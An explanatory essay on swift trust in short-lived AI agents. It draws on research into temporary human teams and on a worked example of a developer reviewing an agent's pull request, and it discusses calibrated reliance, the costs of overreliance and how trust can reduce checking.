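# Swift trust in short-lived AI agents: how it forms, when it misleads and what corrects it

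## Swift trust, short-lived agents and calibrated reliance

People who meet for the first time on a short project often trust one another before they have any evidence of how the others behave. Organisational researchers call this swift trust, and distinguish it from knowledge-based trust, which rests on having seen someone or something perform. The idea comes from research on human teams in the 1990s, and researchers now apply it to machines as well. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) discusses firefighters who search with several robots at once and form no lasting relationship with any of them. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) deals with AI systems that advise people in disaster response and critical care.

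AI agents are programs that carry out a task without step-by-step instruction. Many are short-lived, which means they work for one task or session, then end or give way to another agent, and usually keep no memory of the person they worked for. People judge a short-lived agent's work on much the same evidence they have about a new colleague, which is a role, a label and a first impression. It is unclear whether this evidence is as useful for judging a program.

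Suppose a developer at an insurance company has to review a change to the code that calculates refunds. Twelve minutes ago, a colleague assigned the change to a coding agent, which has now opened a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone must approve before they join the main code. The description is well written, the tests pass, and the change affects nine files. The developer knows the names of the product and the colleague, but nobody has seen this session do any other work, and it will end with this task. She can approve the change, send it back, or spend an hour checking whether it is correct.

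Her position is common. According to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, one developer can start a dozen agent sessions in a morning. Agents take part in more than one in five code reviews on the site, and that figure excludes the pull requests that agents write. GitHub runs its own cloud agent in an "ephemeral" environment behind a firewall. Lack of memory is just as common. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Osmani's *Long-running Agents* repeats the company's comparison with a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive each time remembering nothing. Anthropic's solution was to have one agent set up the working environment and another write the code in it. This gives the project some continuity, but the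 reviewer still knows no more about the session whose work she is reading.

### Why people import trust

*Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (Meyerson, Weick and Kramer, 1996) is about groups of relative strangers who come together for one finite task, often an important one, and then break up. In a film crew, for example, camera operators, electricians and actors arrive from other jobs, start shooting within days and part when filming ends. People in these groups seemed to trust each other from the start, although the usual theory at the time was that trust grows with experience of another person.

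Members of such groups face vulnerability, uncertainty and risk at once. They are vulnerable because one person's mistake can spoil everyone's work, and uncertain because they don't know how able or careful the others are. They take a risk by handing over work or committing money before finding out. They can't rely on waiting for evidence, because the project may end before it arrives.

So people import trust, applying expectations from outside the group to whoever joins it. In the 1996 account, as Kroeger, Racko and Burchell (2021) describe it in *How to create trust quickly*, these expectations come from professional roles, industry habits, cultural cues and occupational stereotypes. Members then behave "as if trust were in place", which can bring about the cooperation they presumed. For example, someone who is given a task without a lecture on how to do it has a reason to do it well.

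Meyerson and colleagues drew testable propositions from this account. Trust should form faster when the labour pool is small and people are more exposed to one another. It should also form faster when members deal with each other as holders of roles rather than as personalities, and it should suffer when someone behaves inconsistently or the roles blur. Early on, members should rely more on categories than on evidence. Moderate dependence on one another should suit swift trust better than very low or very high dependence, presumably because people who barely need each other have little need for trust, while people who depend on each other completely have too much at stake to rely on categories.

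People who trust early also keep hedges, such as an understudy or a second supplier, to limit the damage if their trust is misplaced. The reviewer at the insurance company has a hedge if she can reverse the change quickly, but much less of one if she won't notice an error until ten thousand refunds have gone out wrong.

### What trust can rest on

Roderick Kramer, one of the three who introduced swift trust, later surveyed the bases of trust in *Trust and distrust in organizations* (1999). He lists six: disposition, category, role, rule, third party and history. Each has some counterpart in the reviewer's situation, though some counterparts are much better than others.

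| Basis | Example among people | What the reviewer of an agent's work has |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | A manager who thinks well of people in general gives a newcomer the benefit of the doubt | Her general attitude to AI |
| Category | An employee trusts a stranger because both work for the same company | The word "AI", or the name of the product |
| Role | A passenger trusts an unknown pilot because of what it takes to become one | A title such as "coding agent" |
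| Rule | Engineers at Hewlett-Packard could take lab equipment home, and the open policy led them to expect honesty of each other | A rule about who may approve the agent's changes |
| Third party | A New York clothing firm takes on a new partner through a go-between both sides know | Colleagues' opinions and published test results |
| History | An editor has already worked with an author on three books | Nothing for this session, perhaps something for the same model |

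Swift trust can form quickly because every basis for trust except history is available from the start. Human strangers rely first on labels, then on observed behaviour once there is some to observe. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* reports a similar list for robots: the environment, imported information, a person's general tendency to trust, and cues on the surface of the machine.

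A role in the table can serve as a category cue or as part of a role structure. Job titles, employers' names and the word "AI" are category cues, meaning labels or visible signs that place a teammate in a group. A role structure settles who does, who checks and who answers for each part of the work, whoever fills the roles. A company can give an agent the title "senior reviewer" faster than it can work out who answers for the agent's reviews. GitHub provides a small piece of role structure. The developer who asked its agent for a pull request cannot approve that pull request, so where a repository requires an approving review, at least one other developer has to look. In the refund case, this rule is why the decision has fallen to her and not to the colleague who started the agent.

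People usually draw a mixture of three judgements from these bases. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) separates them into ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is competence in the task at hand. Integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts, such as honesty about what one has and has not done. Benevolence is goodwill towards that person.

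Ability is easy to apply to an agent, as long as the reviewer asks about this kind of change in this kind of code. Integrity applies in a reduced form, as whether the pull request's description matches what the agent did and whether the agent stayed within its instructions. Benevolence is harder to apply, because a session that began twelve minutes ago has no relationship with the reviewer, and any care for users in its behaviour comes from how a company trained the model. She could reasonably ask whether that company's interests match hers, but she would then be judging the company rather than the agent.

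Kroeger and colleagues measured which bases of trust predict which judgements among people. They surveyed 172 project managers and other project professionals, mostly through a British professional association, about the early days of the last project each had completed. Clear roles and the likelihood of working with the same people again predicted trust on all three judgements. Role clarity predicted trust in ability more strongly than trust in benevolence (standardised coefficients of 0.50 and 0.24), while the prospect of future work predicted benevolence more strongly than ability (0.43 and 0.29). A good reputation predicted only trust in ability, and weakly. Certificates, membership of professional bodies, a trusting disposition and acting "as if" trust existed predicted none of the judgements once the other factors were in the model.

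The managers answered a single questionnaire about finished projects, so their answers cannot establish what caused what. Some measures consisted of only one question. Still, the split may apply to agents. A company can quickly give an agent a clear role, and going by these figures, the role would mainly raise people's trust in its ability. Trust in goodwill was associated with the expectation of meeting again, which is absent with a short-lived agent.

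### What makes swift trust reasonable

The survey shows when people trust early, but not when they are right to. For example, members of the Minnesota Mycological Society, a club of amateur mushroom collectors, press newcomers to eat dishes that other members have cooked for the club's banquets, although a wrongly identified mushroom can kill. The newcomer sees the label "member", but eating the food is sensible only because the club trains its members meticulously and a member who makes a careless identification loses credibility for good.

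Among people who work together briefly, four conditions do most of this job: training, licences, reputation and the chance of meeting again.

Training comes closest to having an equivalent in AI agents. A model is trained at length and tested by its developer before release. But professional training also teaches people when to stop and ask, and most people take this for granted when they trust an engineer or a nurse. GitHub warns users of its agent that all AI models "are trained to meet a request", even when they lack the information for a good answer. A human contractor who didn't have the company's refund policy would probably call to ask about it, while an agent may produce nine plausible files without it.

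Under a licensing system, a body outside the firm decides who may practise and can withdraw that permission. The developer reviewing the refund code has no such body to rely on. The vendor's card describing the agent's uses and limits is useful, but the vendor is also the seller. If the finding of Kroeger and colleagues about certificates also applies to licences, licences may do more to make trust deserved than to make people feel it. A missing licence would then do little to make people cautious.

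An agent's session has no past or future, so it cannot gain or lose a reputation through its conduct, a familiar problem wherever identities are disposable. The product and the company do have reputations, and these are of some use, much as a hospital's name is to a patient who has never met the surgeon. But they are averages over many tasks, and the refund code may not resemble those tasks.

People have a reason to behave well when they may meet again. A short-lived agent session has no future work to lose, so threatening it with that loss makes no sense. The vendor wants the customer to renew the subscription, but it will probably never hear about any particular pull request. The colleague who started the agent will be at the next team meeting and can be held accountable for what went into the main codebase. A reviewer who trusts a change because that colleague read it is relying on someone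 with a reputation to protect. But if the colleague passed it on unread, assuming the reviewer would check it, nobody has that reason to be careful.

A category cue could be better evidence about an agent than about a person, provided the category is narrow enough. Two engineers with the same degree can differ enormously in skill and conscientiousness, whereas two sessions of the same model start from the same trained network, so they may resemble each other more closely than any two members of a profession do. A reviewer who has checked fifty changes from one version of a model has learned something about the fifty-first, even if it comes from a new session. The category "AI" is far too broad for her purpose, and the exact version of the model, with the same tools and instructions and on similar tasks, is closer to what she needs.

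The resemblance is limited because sessions of one model vary with the wording of the request, the files they can reach and randomness in text generation. A change of model can also make old experience misleading. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to finish tasks too soon as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle. Anthropic's engineers added a workaround to the software around the model, but the assumption behind it no longer held when they moved to Claude Opus 4.5. A reviewer who had learned to look for unfinished work would have had the same outdated assumption.

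Resemblance also makes agreement between agents weaker evidence. A second human expert who independently approves a design adds a good deal of assurance, but a second copy of the same model adds less than it appears to, because both copies may share a blind spot. The same is true of a dozen sessions in one morning, which can all repeat the same mistake.

### Trust and reliance

The harm or benefit of trusting an agent comes from what people do, so the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes trust from reliance. It adopts Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is acting on the agent's output. Trust is only one influence on reliance, alongside self-confidence, workload and the demands of the task. For example, a tired reviewer may approve a change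 from an agent she distrusts because the workday is ending, while a reviewer who thinks highly of the agent may still read every line because her employer requires it. Many studies nevertheless measure trust by counting acts of reliance, so readers have to check which of the two a result concerns.

Overreliance is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts, and underreliance is the share of right outputs that she rejects or redoes. Suppose an agent produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and the reviewer accepts 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. Her overreliance is 14/20, or 70 per cent, and her underreliance is 4/80, or 5 per cent.

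Overall, she decides correctly in 82 cases out of 100, accepting 76 good outputs and stopping 6 bad ones. A reviewer who approved everything unread would have been correct in 80, so her checking gained only two cases. If *p* is the share of outputs that are right, *O* the overreliance rate and *U* the underreliance rate, the share of correct decisions is *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *O*). With *p* at 0.8, most of the total comes from the first term, so the share of correct decisions can look respectable even when *O* is high.

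Now let her trust rise or fall while her ability to tell right from wrong stays about the same.

| Reviewer | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Overreliance | Underreliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 76 | 14 | 70% | 5% | 82 |
| More trusting | 78 | 16 | 80% | 2.5% | 82 |
| More sceptical | 64 | 8 | 40% | 20% | 76 |
| Original trust, better evidence | 76 | 4 | 20% | 5% | 92 |

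More trust makes her readier to accept everything, so underreliance falls and overreliance rises. Less trust has the opposite effect. The best level of trust depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrong acceptance does no more harm than a needless rejection, the sceptic does worst of the four. If it does more than twice as much harm, the sceptic does better than the original reviewer. With refund payments, it may well do fifty times as much. A company that sets out to "increase trust in AI" is in effect choosing a row of the table, perhaps without having worked out how much harm each kind of mistake does.

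In the last row, the reviewer accepts the same number of good outputs but stops sixteen of the twenty bad ones, because she can tell them apart using, for example, a test that recalculates last month's refunds. This is calibrated reliance, which means accepting outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Nobody achieves it perfectly, and a change in attitude alone does not bring it closer. Attitudes also change for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* describes an operator under heavy workload whose trust drops because the system's behaviour is unclear, even though the system is performing correctly.

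A more accurate agent does not remove the problem either. Suppose 95 outputs in 100 are right and the reviewer's habits stay the same. She now accepts three or four of the five wrong outputs, so the damage shrinks, but her overreliance is still 70 per cent. She also sees an error only once in twenty reviews, which gives her little practice at spotting one. Outside an experiment, nobody can fill in the table at the time of review, because nobody can tell the wrong outputs she accepted from the right ones until a customer complains.

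In the evidence that the National Academies committee reviewed, matching trust to a system's abilities does not reliably produce better results. When the person and the machine tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, calibration makes no difference to the outcome, because a reviewer who doubts the agent would make the same mistake herself. It can also be sensible to rely on a system that does a job worse than a person would, if that frees the person for something more important. A developer with twelve pull requests waiting and time to read only three properly might accept a change to the wording of a help page on the basis of a label and passing tests, and spend her time on the refund code.

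## Human strangers on short projects: trust from labels, then from behaviour

Researchers have often studied swift trust in students because course projects, like film crews, bring together strangers who work together for a few weeks and then part. In *Is Anybody Out There?*, Jarvenpaa, Knoll and Leidner (1998) followed 75 student teams for eight weeks. Each team had four to six members, who lived in different countries and worked remotely.

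Early in the project, members' trust in the team depended most on whether their teammates seemed to have integrity and least on whether they seemed benevolent. Perceived ability also mattered, though less as the weeks went by, while the effect of members' general readiness to trust people stayed about the same. Integrity may be the easiest quality to observe in a team that mostly exchanges messages. Teammates can see whether someone sends a draft when promised, but it is harder to judge goodwill from a few e-mails.

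These teams did two weeks of trust-building exercises, which significantly affected how members rated one another's ability, integrity and benevolence. Groups that have to start work on their first day don't get this preparation.

Jarvenpaa and colleagues read the e-mails of six teams, the three with the most trust and the three with the least, to find out what trusting teams did differently. The high-trust teams used a set of strategies that the others used rarely or never, which the researchers took as a sign of swift trust. *Virtual Teams in Times of Pandemic*, a review of research on remote teams, links rapid trust to early communication and a positive tone. It also lists timely replies, openness and feedback among the influences on trust in such teams. But a comparison of six teams from the two extremes cannot establish whether, for example, quick replies create trust or result from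 it.

### Why early trust breaks easily

In *Communication and Trust in Global Virtual Teams*, Jarvenpaa and Leidner (1999) studied such teams more closely in a series of case studies. They concluded that these teams may have a form of swift trust, but that it is "very fragile and temporal". It needs further communication to last.

One likely reason is that members have little else to judge each other by. Someone who has worked with a colleague for three years can treat an unanswered message as an exception, but in a ten-day-old team it may be much of what they know about that colleague. Distance makes this worse because a teammate in another country can't tell whether the cause is illness, a broken connection or laziness.

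Agreed norms may help early trust survive. *Swift trust in global virtual teams* (Crisp and Jarvenpaa, 2013) distinguishes early trusting beliefs, which members form from group labels and similar cues, from normative actions. Members take normative actions when they set standards for their joint work and act on them, for example by agreeing on a schedule and checking one another's progress. Early trust gives people the confidence to begin, and once they have kept a few deadlines, they have better reasons for trust than the original labels. But if early trust is low, members can see the same actions as an attempt at control, and may hear a request for a progress report as an accusation.

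The review of distance teams similarly describes how rapid trust may improve performance by raising members' confidence and their later trust. An agent that lasts for one task cannot build up a record of met deadlines. Its reviewer sees only one delivery, so any agreed standard has to prove useful on that delivery.

Trust also seems to work differently as a team gets older. *Toward Contextualized Theories of Trust* (Jarvenpaa, Shaw and Staples, 2004) reports two studies of when trust matters. Early on, members who believed the others were trustworthy also trusted the team more and thought it more cohesive. Later, trust had an indirect effect by changing how communication within the team related to members' opinions of it. For instance, a curt message might do less harm in a team whose members trust it. These effects were on opinions, and a cohesive team can still produce poor work, especially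 if its members trust one another too much to check it.

### Three fictional teammates

In a real team, people see labels, behaviour and results together, so it is hard to tell which of them they are responding to. Robert, Dennis and Hung (2009) separated them in *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust*, an experiment in which 203 American business students read about a fictional team.

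The experiment began with a sham test of perception. Participants looked at eight optical illusions by M. C. Escher and reported which image they saw first. Whatever they answered, the researchers told them they were "grounding-oriented", meaning they took in the whole before the details. Other people were supposedly "figural-oriented" and noticed striking details first. This put every participant in a group that had meant nothing to them a few minutes earlier. They then answered questions about how much they trusted people in general, and about whether grounding-oriented people were more trustworthy, more honest and better at their work.

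Next, participants were given descriptions of Tom, Peter and Jane, three third-year management students who had to build a website for business school applicants. The descriptions were almost identical, except that Tom was grounding-oriented while Peter and Jane were figural-oriented. Participants rated how much they trusted each student and how risky the project seemed. The trust ratings measured swift trust because participants had not yet seen any of the students do anything.

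They then read what the three said to one another over the two weeks of the project. Half the participants read it as e-mails and half as a series of meetings, with the same words in both. The researchers had taken the situations from earlier studies of distance teams, including the two studies of student teams above, and gave each character one strong point:

- Peter is able. He promises the web pages within a week, says on day 10 that they will be ready that night, and admits on day 11 that he hasn't started. By day 13 the pages load perfectly, and he leaves the others to finish because he has promised to take his girlfriend out.
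- Jane has integrity. She warns the others at the start that the project isn't her priority but says she will do her part. She does it, and Tom complains that her text doesn't flow.
- Tom is benevolent. He forgets a list of links he had agreed to send and struggles with the database, but he offers to finish the work himself so that nobody gets a lower grade.

Finally, participants imagined joining these three for a similar project with higher stakes and rated them again. The new project would count for 15 per cent of the participant's own grade but only 5 per cent of everyone else's.

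The table gives standardised coefficients for the predictors of participants' belief that a teammate was trustworthy. A coefficient of 0.3 means that when the predictor is one standard deviation higher, trust is 0.3 standard deviations higher, if the other predictors stay the same.

| Predictor of trust | Before seeing behaviour | After seeing behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| General disposition to trust | 0.317 | 0.034 (not significant) |
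| Favouring one's own group | 0.132 | 0.025 (not significant) |
| Teammate's perceived ability | – | 0.422 |
| Teammate's perceived integrity | – | 0.298 |
| Teammate's perceived benevolence | – | 0.138 |

Before participants had seen any behaviour, their own disposition affected their trust more than twice as much as the label did. Afterwards neither had a detectable effect, and trust depended instead on their judgements of what the teammates had done. Benevolence mattered least, as it had in the 75 student teams. This makes the findings easier to apply to AI agents, since benevolence is the quality hardest to ascribe to them.

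The published correlations give little support to the idea that labels affected trust indirectly, through the ratings of ability, integrity and benevolence. A participant who favoured Tom's group might have read his conduct more kindly and rated him higher, which would explain why the label dropped out of the model. But after the transcript, the correlations between favouring one's own group and the three ratings were close to zero, at 0.05 to 0.07. The correlations for general disposition were 0.06 to 0.11.

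The coefficient of 0.132 also needs care because it comes from a model that pools the ratings of all three characters, two of whom belonged to the other group. As Robert and colleagues describe the analysis, it measures whether people who thought well of grounding-oriented people rated all three characters higher, not how much extra trust Tom received for sharing the participant's label. The pooling also treated ratings from 203 people as some 600 separate cases, which can make small effects look more certain than they are. Robert and colleagues suggest that real categories such as occupation may have much stronger effects than an invented one, which is plausible, but their experiment did not test this.

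The experiment also shows why people who trust a teammate may still be unwilling to depend on them. Participants said whether they would be comfortable giving each teammate complete responsibility for the project. Their answers depended on the gap between trust and perceived risk, with a coefficient of 0.372 before the transcript and 0.555 after it. Working by e-mail made the project seem riskier than working in meetings, with average perceived risk at 3.43 against 2.69 at first and 4.17 against 3.75 later. The rise over time may reflect the higher stakes of the second project as much as anything Peter or Tom did.

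Behaviour predicted participants' stated willingness to depend on a teammate much better than labels did. The model that based trust only on labels and disposition explained 16 per cent of the variation in that willingness, while the later model explained 56 per cent. But the transcript was unusually rich evidence, because the researchers had packed two weeks of promises, excuses and results into a few minutes' reading and revised the text until each character's strong point stood out. The developer reviewing the refund code has only the agent's description and the changes themselves.

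### What remains of the first judgement

Labels no longer had a direct influence once participants had read the transcript, but the first judgement as a whole still did. Participants who were more willing to depend on a teammate at the start were also more willing at the end (coefficient 0.217). Robert and colleagues think the first judgement affected how people read the evidence, since people tend to notice what supports an opinion they already hold and discount what doesn't.

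The positive coefficient could also reflect stable differences in how willing participants were to hand over their work. At the first rating, the three teammates were nearly identical on paper, so much of the variation must have come from the participants. They would answer the same questions in much the same way twice, and this alone would produce a positive coefficient without any bias in how they read the transcript.

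Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025), in *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, tested the idea of biased reading more directly, with 204 employees in Switzerland. Participants imagined that their own team was hiring and watched a staged interview with a job candidate. The interviewer brought up a mistake from her last job, where she had e-mailed sensitive information to a whole department instead of only to her supervisor. In one version she apologised and explained that she hadn't known how to set up a distribution list. In the other she denied the accusation and blamed unclear instructions. After their first ratings, all participants learned from a chat between the interviewer and a colleague that the candidate had helped to keep a local volleyball club going.

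This good news did not raise trust more for the candidate who apologised, although the researchers had predicted it would because it fitted the better impression she had made. It added to trust whatever the first impression had been, and the apology's advantage lasted. Participants also expected their team to work together better if the candidate who had apologised joined it.

So a first impression can last without distorting how people interpret later information, if they keep counting the earlier information alongside the new. Whether they should depends on how informative the first impression was. People could learn something about Bloom from her apology, but nothing about Tom from the result of a sham test. The volleyball club was clearly good news and had nothing to do with the job. Ambiguous evidence about someone's work, such as a late but excellent web page, probably leaves more room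 for bias.

If people add new evidence to old, a reviewer who starts out trusting an agent too much will correct this once she has seen enough mistakes. But seeing more mistakes may not help if people interpret new evidence in the light of the old. In either case, if the agent disappears after one task, she may not see enough to correct her view.

### Trust within seconds

Sometimes there is no time to read anything. In *Trust After Just 45 Seconds?*, Olsen, v. Heesch and colleagues (2020) showed 280 adults, mostly students in Bergen, one of four short videos of a road accident at night. A car is on fire, gas may be leaking and several people are missing in the water beside the road. The viewer takes the place of a driver who has just arrived, and a stranger who got there first takes the lead. The stranger either gives orders or consults the driver, and is either calm or nervous. When calm,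 the stranger uses gestures to emphasise their words, and when nervous, they scratch their neck.

Viewers trusted the calm helper who gave orders most and the nervous one who consulted least, a difference of 1.50 points on a seven-point scale. Each cue raised trust more when combined with the other. Giving orders rather than consulting added 1.03 points for a calm helper but only 0.22 for a nervous one. Calm added 1.28 points for a helper who gave orders and 0.47 for one who consulted. Olsen and colleagues concede that viewers may have mistaken calm for confidence.

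None of these helpers wore anything to show who they were. Brodin, Fernlund and Prytz (2025), in *The effect of leadership, emotional stability, and expertise marker on swift trust*, rewrote as text the videos of the most trusted helper, who was calm and gave orders, and the least trusted, who was nervous and consulted. In half the texts, the helper wore a reflective vest labelled "civil response person", the name of a Swedish scheme that gives local volunteers basic emergency training and sends them out ahead of the professionals. The participants were 93 people recruited at a university in southern Sweden.

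The vest made no clear difference to trust overall, because it raised trust in the calm helper by 0.77 points and lowered trust in the nervous one by 0.58. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was (p = 0.024). The calm helper's trust score was 1.50 points higher than the nervous one's without the vest and 2.85 points higher with it.

Brodin and colleagues suggest that people expect someone with a mark of expertise to behave in a certain way. If so, the label sets a standard, and its holder gains by meeting it and loses by falling short. Robert's students had relied on a label until they could observe behaviour. In the accident, people saw both at once and judged the behaviour by the label.

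The result comes from fewer than 25 people per version, some of whom may not have known what a civil response person was. The calm helper also differed from the nervous one in two ways, so it is unclear whether the vest made people less tolerant of nervousness or of consultation. If the pattern holds, an AI agent with an expert title would gain trust by sounding sure of itself, which a language model can do whether or not its answer is right.

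Experimental results differ on how much a person's general disposition matters. Robert and colleagues found it was the strongest predictor of swift trust, Brodin and colleagues found a modest but clear link (r = 0.23), and Olsen and colleagues found no significant link. Perhaps people rely less on their own outlook when they watch a video than when they read a description. But Olsen and Brodin both measured disposition with a single question, so measurement may explain the difference.

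### Invented situations and student volunteers

Most of these studies use vignettes, in which researchers present an invented situation in words or on video and ask people how they would respond. The great advantage is that researchers can control what varies. Brodin's experiment presented everyone with the same burning car, so a difference in responses between versions must come from the vest, the helper's conduct or chance. At a real accident, the person with the vest would probably also know more about first aid, and bystanders might be responding to that.

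However, participants in a vignette study face no consequences for trusting the wrong person. Robert and colleagues defend the method with an analysis of many earlier studies on how explanations for a decision relate to people's reactions. The average correlation was 0.34 in studies that used vignettes and 0.33 in those that did not. This is somewhat reassuring, but accepting an explanation is quite different from handing work to a stranger, and even more different from following a stranger towards a fire.

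Experiments with real choices can fill part of this gap. Bos, Olson and colleagues (2002) had groups play a social dilemma game face to face, by video, by audio or by text chat. In the game, everyone does well if all cooperate, but each player is tempted to take advantage of the others. Text produced significantly less trust than any of the other three, which fits the students' view that a project run by e-mail was riskier. Groups that used video or audio did nearly as well as those that met in person, but they took longer to reach full cooperation, and their trust suffered more when someone behaved selfishly. This last effect would be hard to find with a vignette, because nobody actually takes advantage of the participant.

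Relying on students causes a different problem. They are reasonable stand-ins for the bystanders who usually reach a car accident first, as Olsen and colleagues point out, but tell us less about people who do rescue work for a living. An earlier study of Scandinavian military officers found that leaders won swift trust by listening and involving others, roughly the opposite of the result in Bergen. Olsen and colleagues think experienced rescue workers might also prefer a leader who consults them. Similarly, a senior developer and a trainee may respond differently to an agent that announces what it has done and one that asks questions first, and results from students would apply better to the trainee.

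The vignettes also have no right answer. The video of the burning car ends after 45 seconds and the accident never took place, so nobody can say whether the calm helper knew what to do. Olsen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether trust was accurate. Ratings like theirs show which cues make people trust a stranger, but researchers need tasks with results they can score to identify overreliance and underreliance.

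## Human teams that trusted early and checked less

In *Team adaptation in dynamic environments*, Thommes (2021) tested whether newly formed teams examine information less closely and make worse decisions when their members trust one another. The experiment used simulated emergencies with results that researchers could score. Thommes first published it with Sjir Uitdewilligen as *Healthy Suspicion* (2019).

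The participants were 136 psychology students in 40 teams of three or four. Each team had to limit the damage from a fire at the lowest possible cost. The fire commander knew how many trucks each station had, the police officer knew which roads to close, and the chemical specialist could calculate the risk that other buildings would catch fire. At the start, nobody knew who had which information.

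Before working together, students learned their own role and took a test on it. Thommes then gave them false feedback. Students in the high-trust teams heard that everyone's results were a good basis for the task. Students in the low-trust teams heard that their own result was good but that at least one teammate had made multiple mistakes. After two practice scenarios, the teams had ten minutes for each of four more. Two of the four resembled the practice, and the other two introduced something new, such as a bomb threat, that forced the team to change its priorities.

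Three master's students listened to recordings of the teams and scored how deeply they discussed their information. A bare fact or decision earned one point, a remark that built on someone else's earned two, and a new idea for solving a problem earned three. The study measured performance by how close a team's costs came to the lowest possible.

| | Routine scenarios | Novel scenarios |
|---|---|---|
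| High-trust feedback and depth of discussion (correlation) | −0.44 | −0.39 |
| Effect of deeper discussion on performance (coefficient in Thommes's model) | about 0 | 0.16 |
| Depth of discussion and performance (correlation of team averages) | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.10 (not significant) |
| High-trust feedback and performance (correlation) | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |

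Teams that heard good things about their members discussed their information less deeply in both kinds of scenario. In Thommes's statistical model, deeper discussion improved decisions only in novel scenarios. There, this positive feedback slightly lowered performance by making discussion shallower (indirect effect −0.06).

The evidence that high-trust teams discussed less is much stronger than the evidence that they made worse decisions. They performed about as well as the other teams overall, even in the novel scenarios. The simple correlations between discussion and performance are also weak, and slightly higher for routine scenarios than for novel ones, so the harm appears only in the statistical model.

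### How trust can replace checking

Thommes's explanation builds on a theory that people in groups put only as much effort into processing information as they think is needed. If the fire commander believes the chemical specialist is good at the job, the commander has little reason to ask how the specialist estimated a risk or to compare the estimate with what the police officer knows. The team settles on an answer sooner and uses the procedure that worked during practice. That procedure still fits a routine fire, where more questions would mostly take up time. But after a bomb threat, it may send the trucks down the wrong road, and the police officer may be the only one who has the information that would reveal the mistake.

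Time saved on routine work is plausibly part of this explanation, but the experiment didn't measure it because every team had the same ten minutes. The results do suggest that deeper discussion brought little benefit when the scenario was familiar.

The students showed no sign of being more thorough when a problem was unfamiliar. Their average discussion score was 93 in routine scenarios and 88 in novel ones, although the scenarios differed in content, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Saving effort on routine work would do no harm if trusting teams looked more closely whenever the situation changed.

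It is also unclear whether the false feedback worked by changing trust. After the first practice scenario, members rated their trust in their teammates on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.56 in the low-trust teams and 5.37 in the high-trust teams, which is the opposite of the intended order, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Thommes suggests that members started with the intended level of trust and revised it once they had seen each other work, but kept the habits they had formed in those first minutes.

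A simpler explanation is that people who hear that a teammate has made mistakes have a reason to be careful, however much they trust their teammates. Partway through the session, the experimenter also told the low-trust teams to check their calculations more carefully, and told the high-trust teams that everyone seemed to have understood their role. Judging by the order of events, three of the four scored scenarios came after these messages. The warnings seem to have worked, which may be enough for a manager who only wants more careful discussion, but they make the experiment weaker evidence that trust itself replaces checking.

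In a second experiment, described in *Is Trust Always Better than Distrust?* (2015), Lowry, Schuetzler and colleagues created distrust in some short-term online teams. These teams did significantly better than every control group on a non-routine decision. Thommes reports that distrust made no difference on routine decisions.

Distrust goes further than low trust because it means expecting bad intentions. Thommes's students had heard only that a teammate was error-prone. Distrust is probably easier to maintain online, between people who meet only for one task, than in a team that has to keep working together.

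### Teams that stay together for months

Langfred (2004) surveyed self-managing teams of MBA students after four months together. Teams whose members trusted one another more monitored each other less. According to Thommes, teams that monitored less performed worse when individual autonomy was high, meaning that members did their own parts of the work more independently, but performed better when autonomy was low.

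Langfred's explanation is that independent work needs more monitoring to prevent mistakes and poor coordination. If four students write separate chapters of a report at home, nobody will notice that two chapters use different sales figures unless someone reads both. Students writing the report together at one table will probably notice without formal checks, which would take time away from writing. *Too much of a good thing*, a WashU article about the study, quotes Langfred as saying that "all teams need at least some level of monitoring", but his results suggest that teams with little autonomy can have too much.

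After four months, members' trust was based on experience as well as first impressions, so it was no longer purely swift trust. It is also uncertain which caused which. People who trust their teammates may check less, but people who check less also find fewer mistakes and so have less reason to lose trust.

Miles (2016), in *Trust Development and Performance in Self-Managed Teams*, tracked trust in 96 teams from an early stage of a 15-week project. Members trusted their team more at the start if they were demographically similar and if they tended to trust people in general. Neither is much evidence of whether a teammate can do the work. Teams with high early trust performed worse overall than teams that built trust more slowly. Late in the project, however, trust helped teams turn good past performance into good later performance.

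In Miles's teams, results did not predict how much members trusted their team afterwards, but unequal contributions lowered trust. Participants in the experiment with Tom, Peter and Jane relied on behaviour as soon as they could see it. Miles's teams also seem to have paid attention to behaviour, but only to whether members did their share and not to whether the work was good. Trust may therefore survive a poor grade if everyone worked equally hard on the report.

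Miles's trusting teams may have done worse for a reason other than missing checks. Miles also points out that people who trust early are vulnerable to teammates who leave the work to others. Such teammates could lose a team marks even if its members checked everything they received.

### Trust and speaking up

Other research is more favourable to trust. Thommes cites two reviews of many earlier studies that found a moderate positive correlation between trust and team performance. In *How Does Trust Affect the Performance of Ongoing Teams?* (2010), de Jong and Elfring found that trust improved performance in established teams of tax consultants, partly through more effort and monitoring. In Langfred's student teams, by contrast, trust was associated with less monitoring.

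Monitoring may mean different things in established and new teams. A tax consultant who asks how a colleague's calculation is going may be offering help, and the colleague is more likely to take it that way if they trust each other. The same question may be less welcome in a new team, whose members have no history of working together.

Trust may also make people more willing to speak up. CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, distinguishes trust in other people's behaviour from psychological safety, which is people's confidence that they can ask a question, disagree or admit a mistake without being punished or ridiculed. According to some theories of teamwork, trust increases this safety and so helps a team adapt. A chemical specialist who expects a fair hearing may admit to being unsure of an estimate, and the commander then learns about the problem without having to check.

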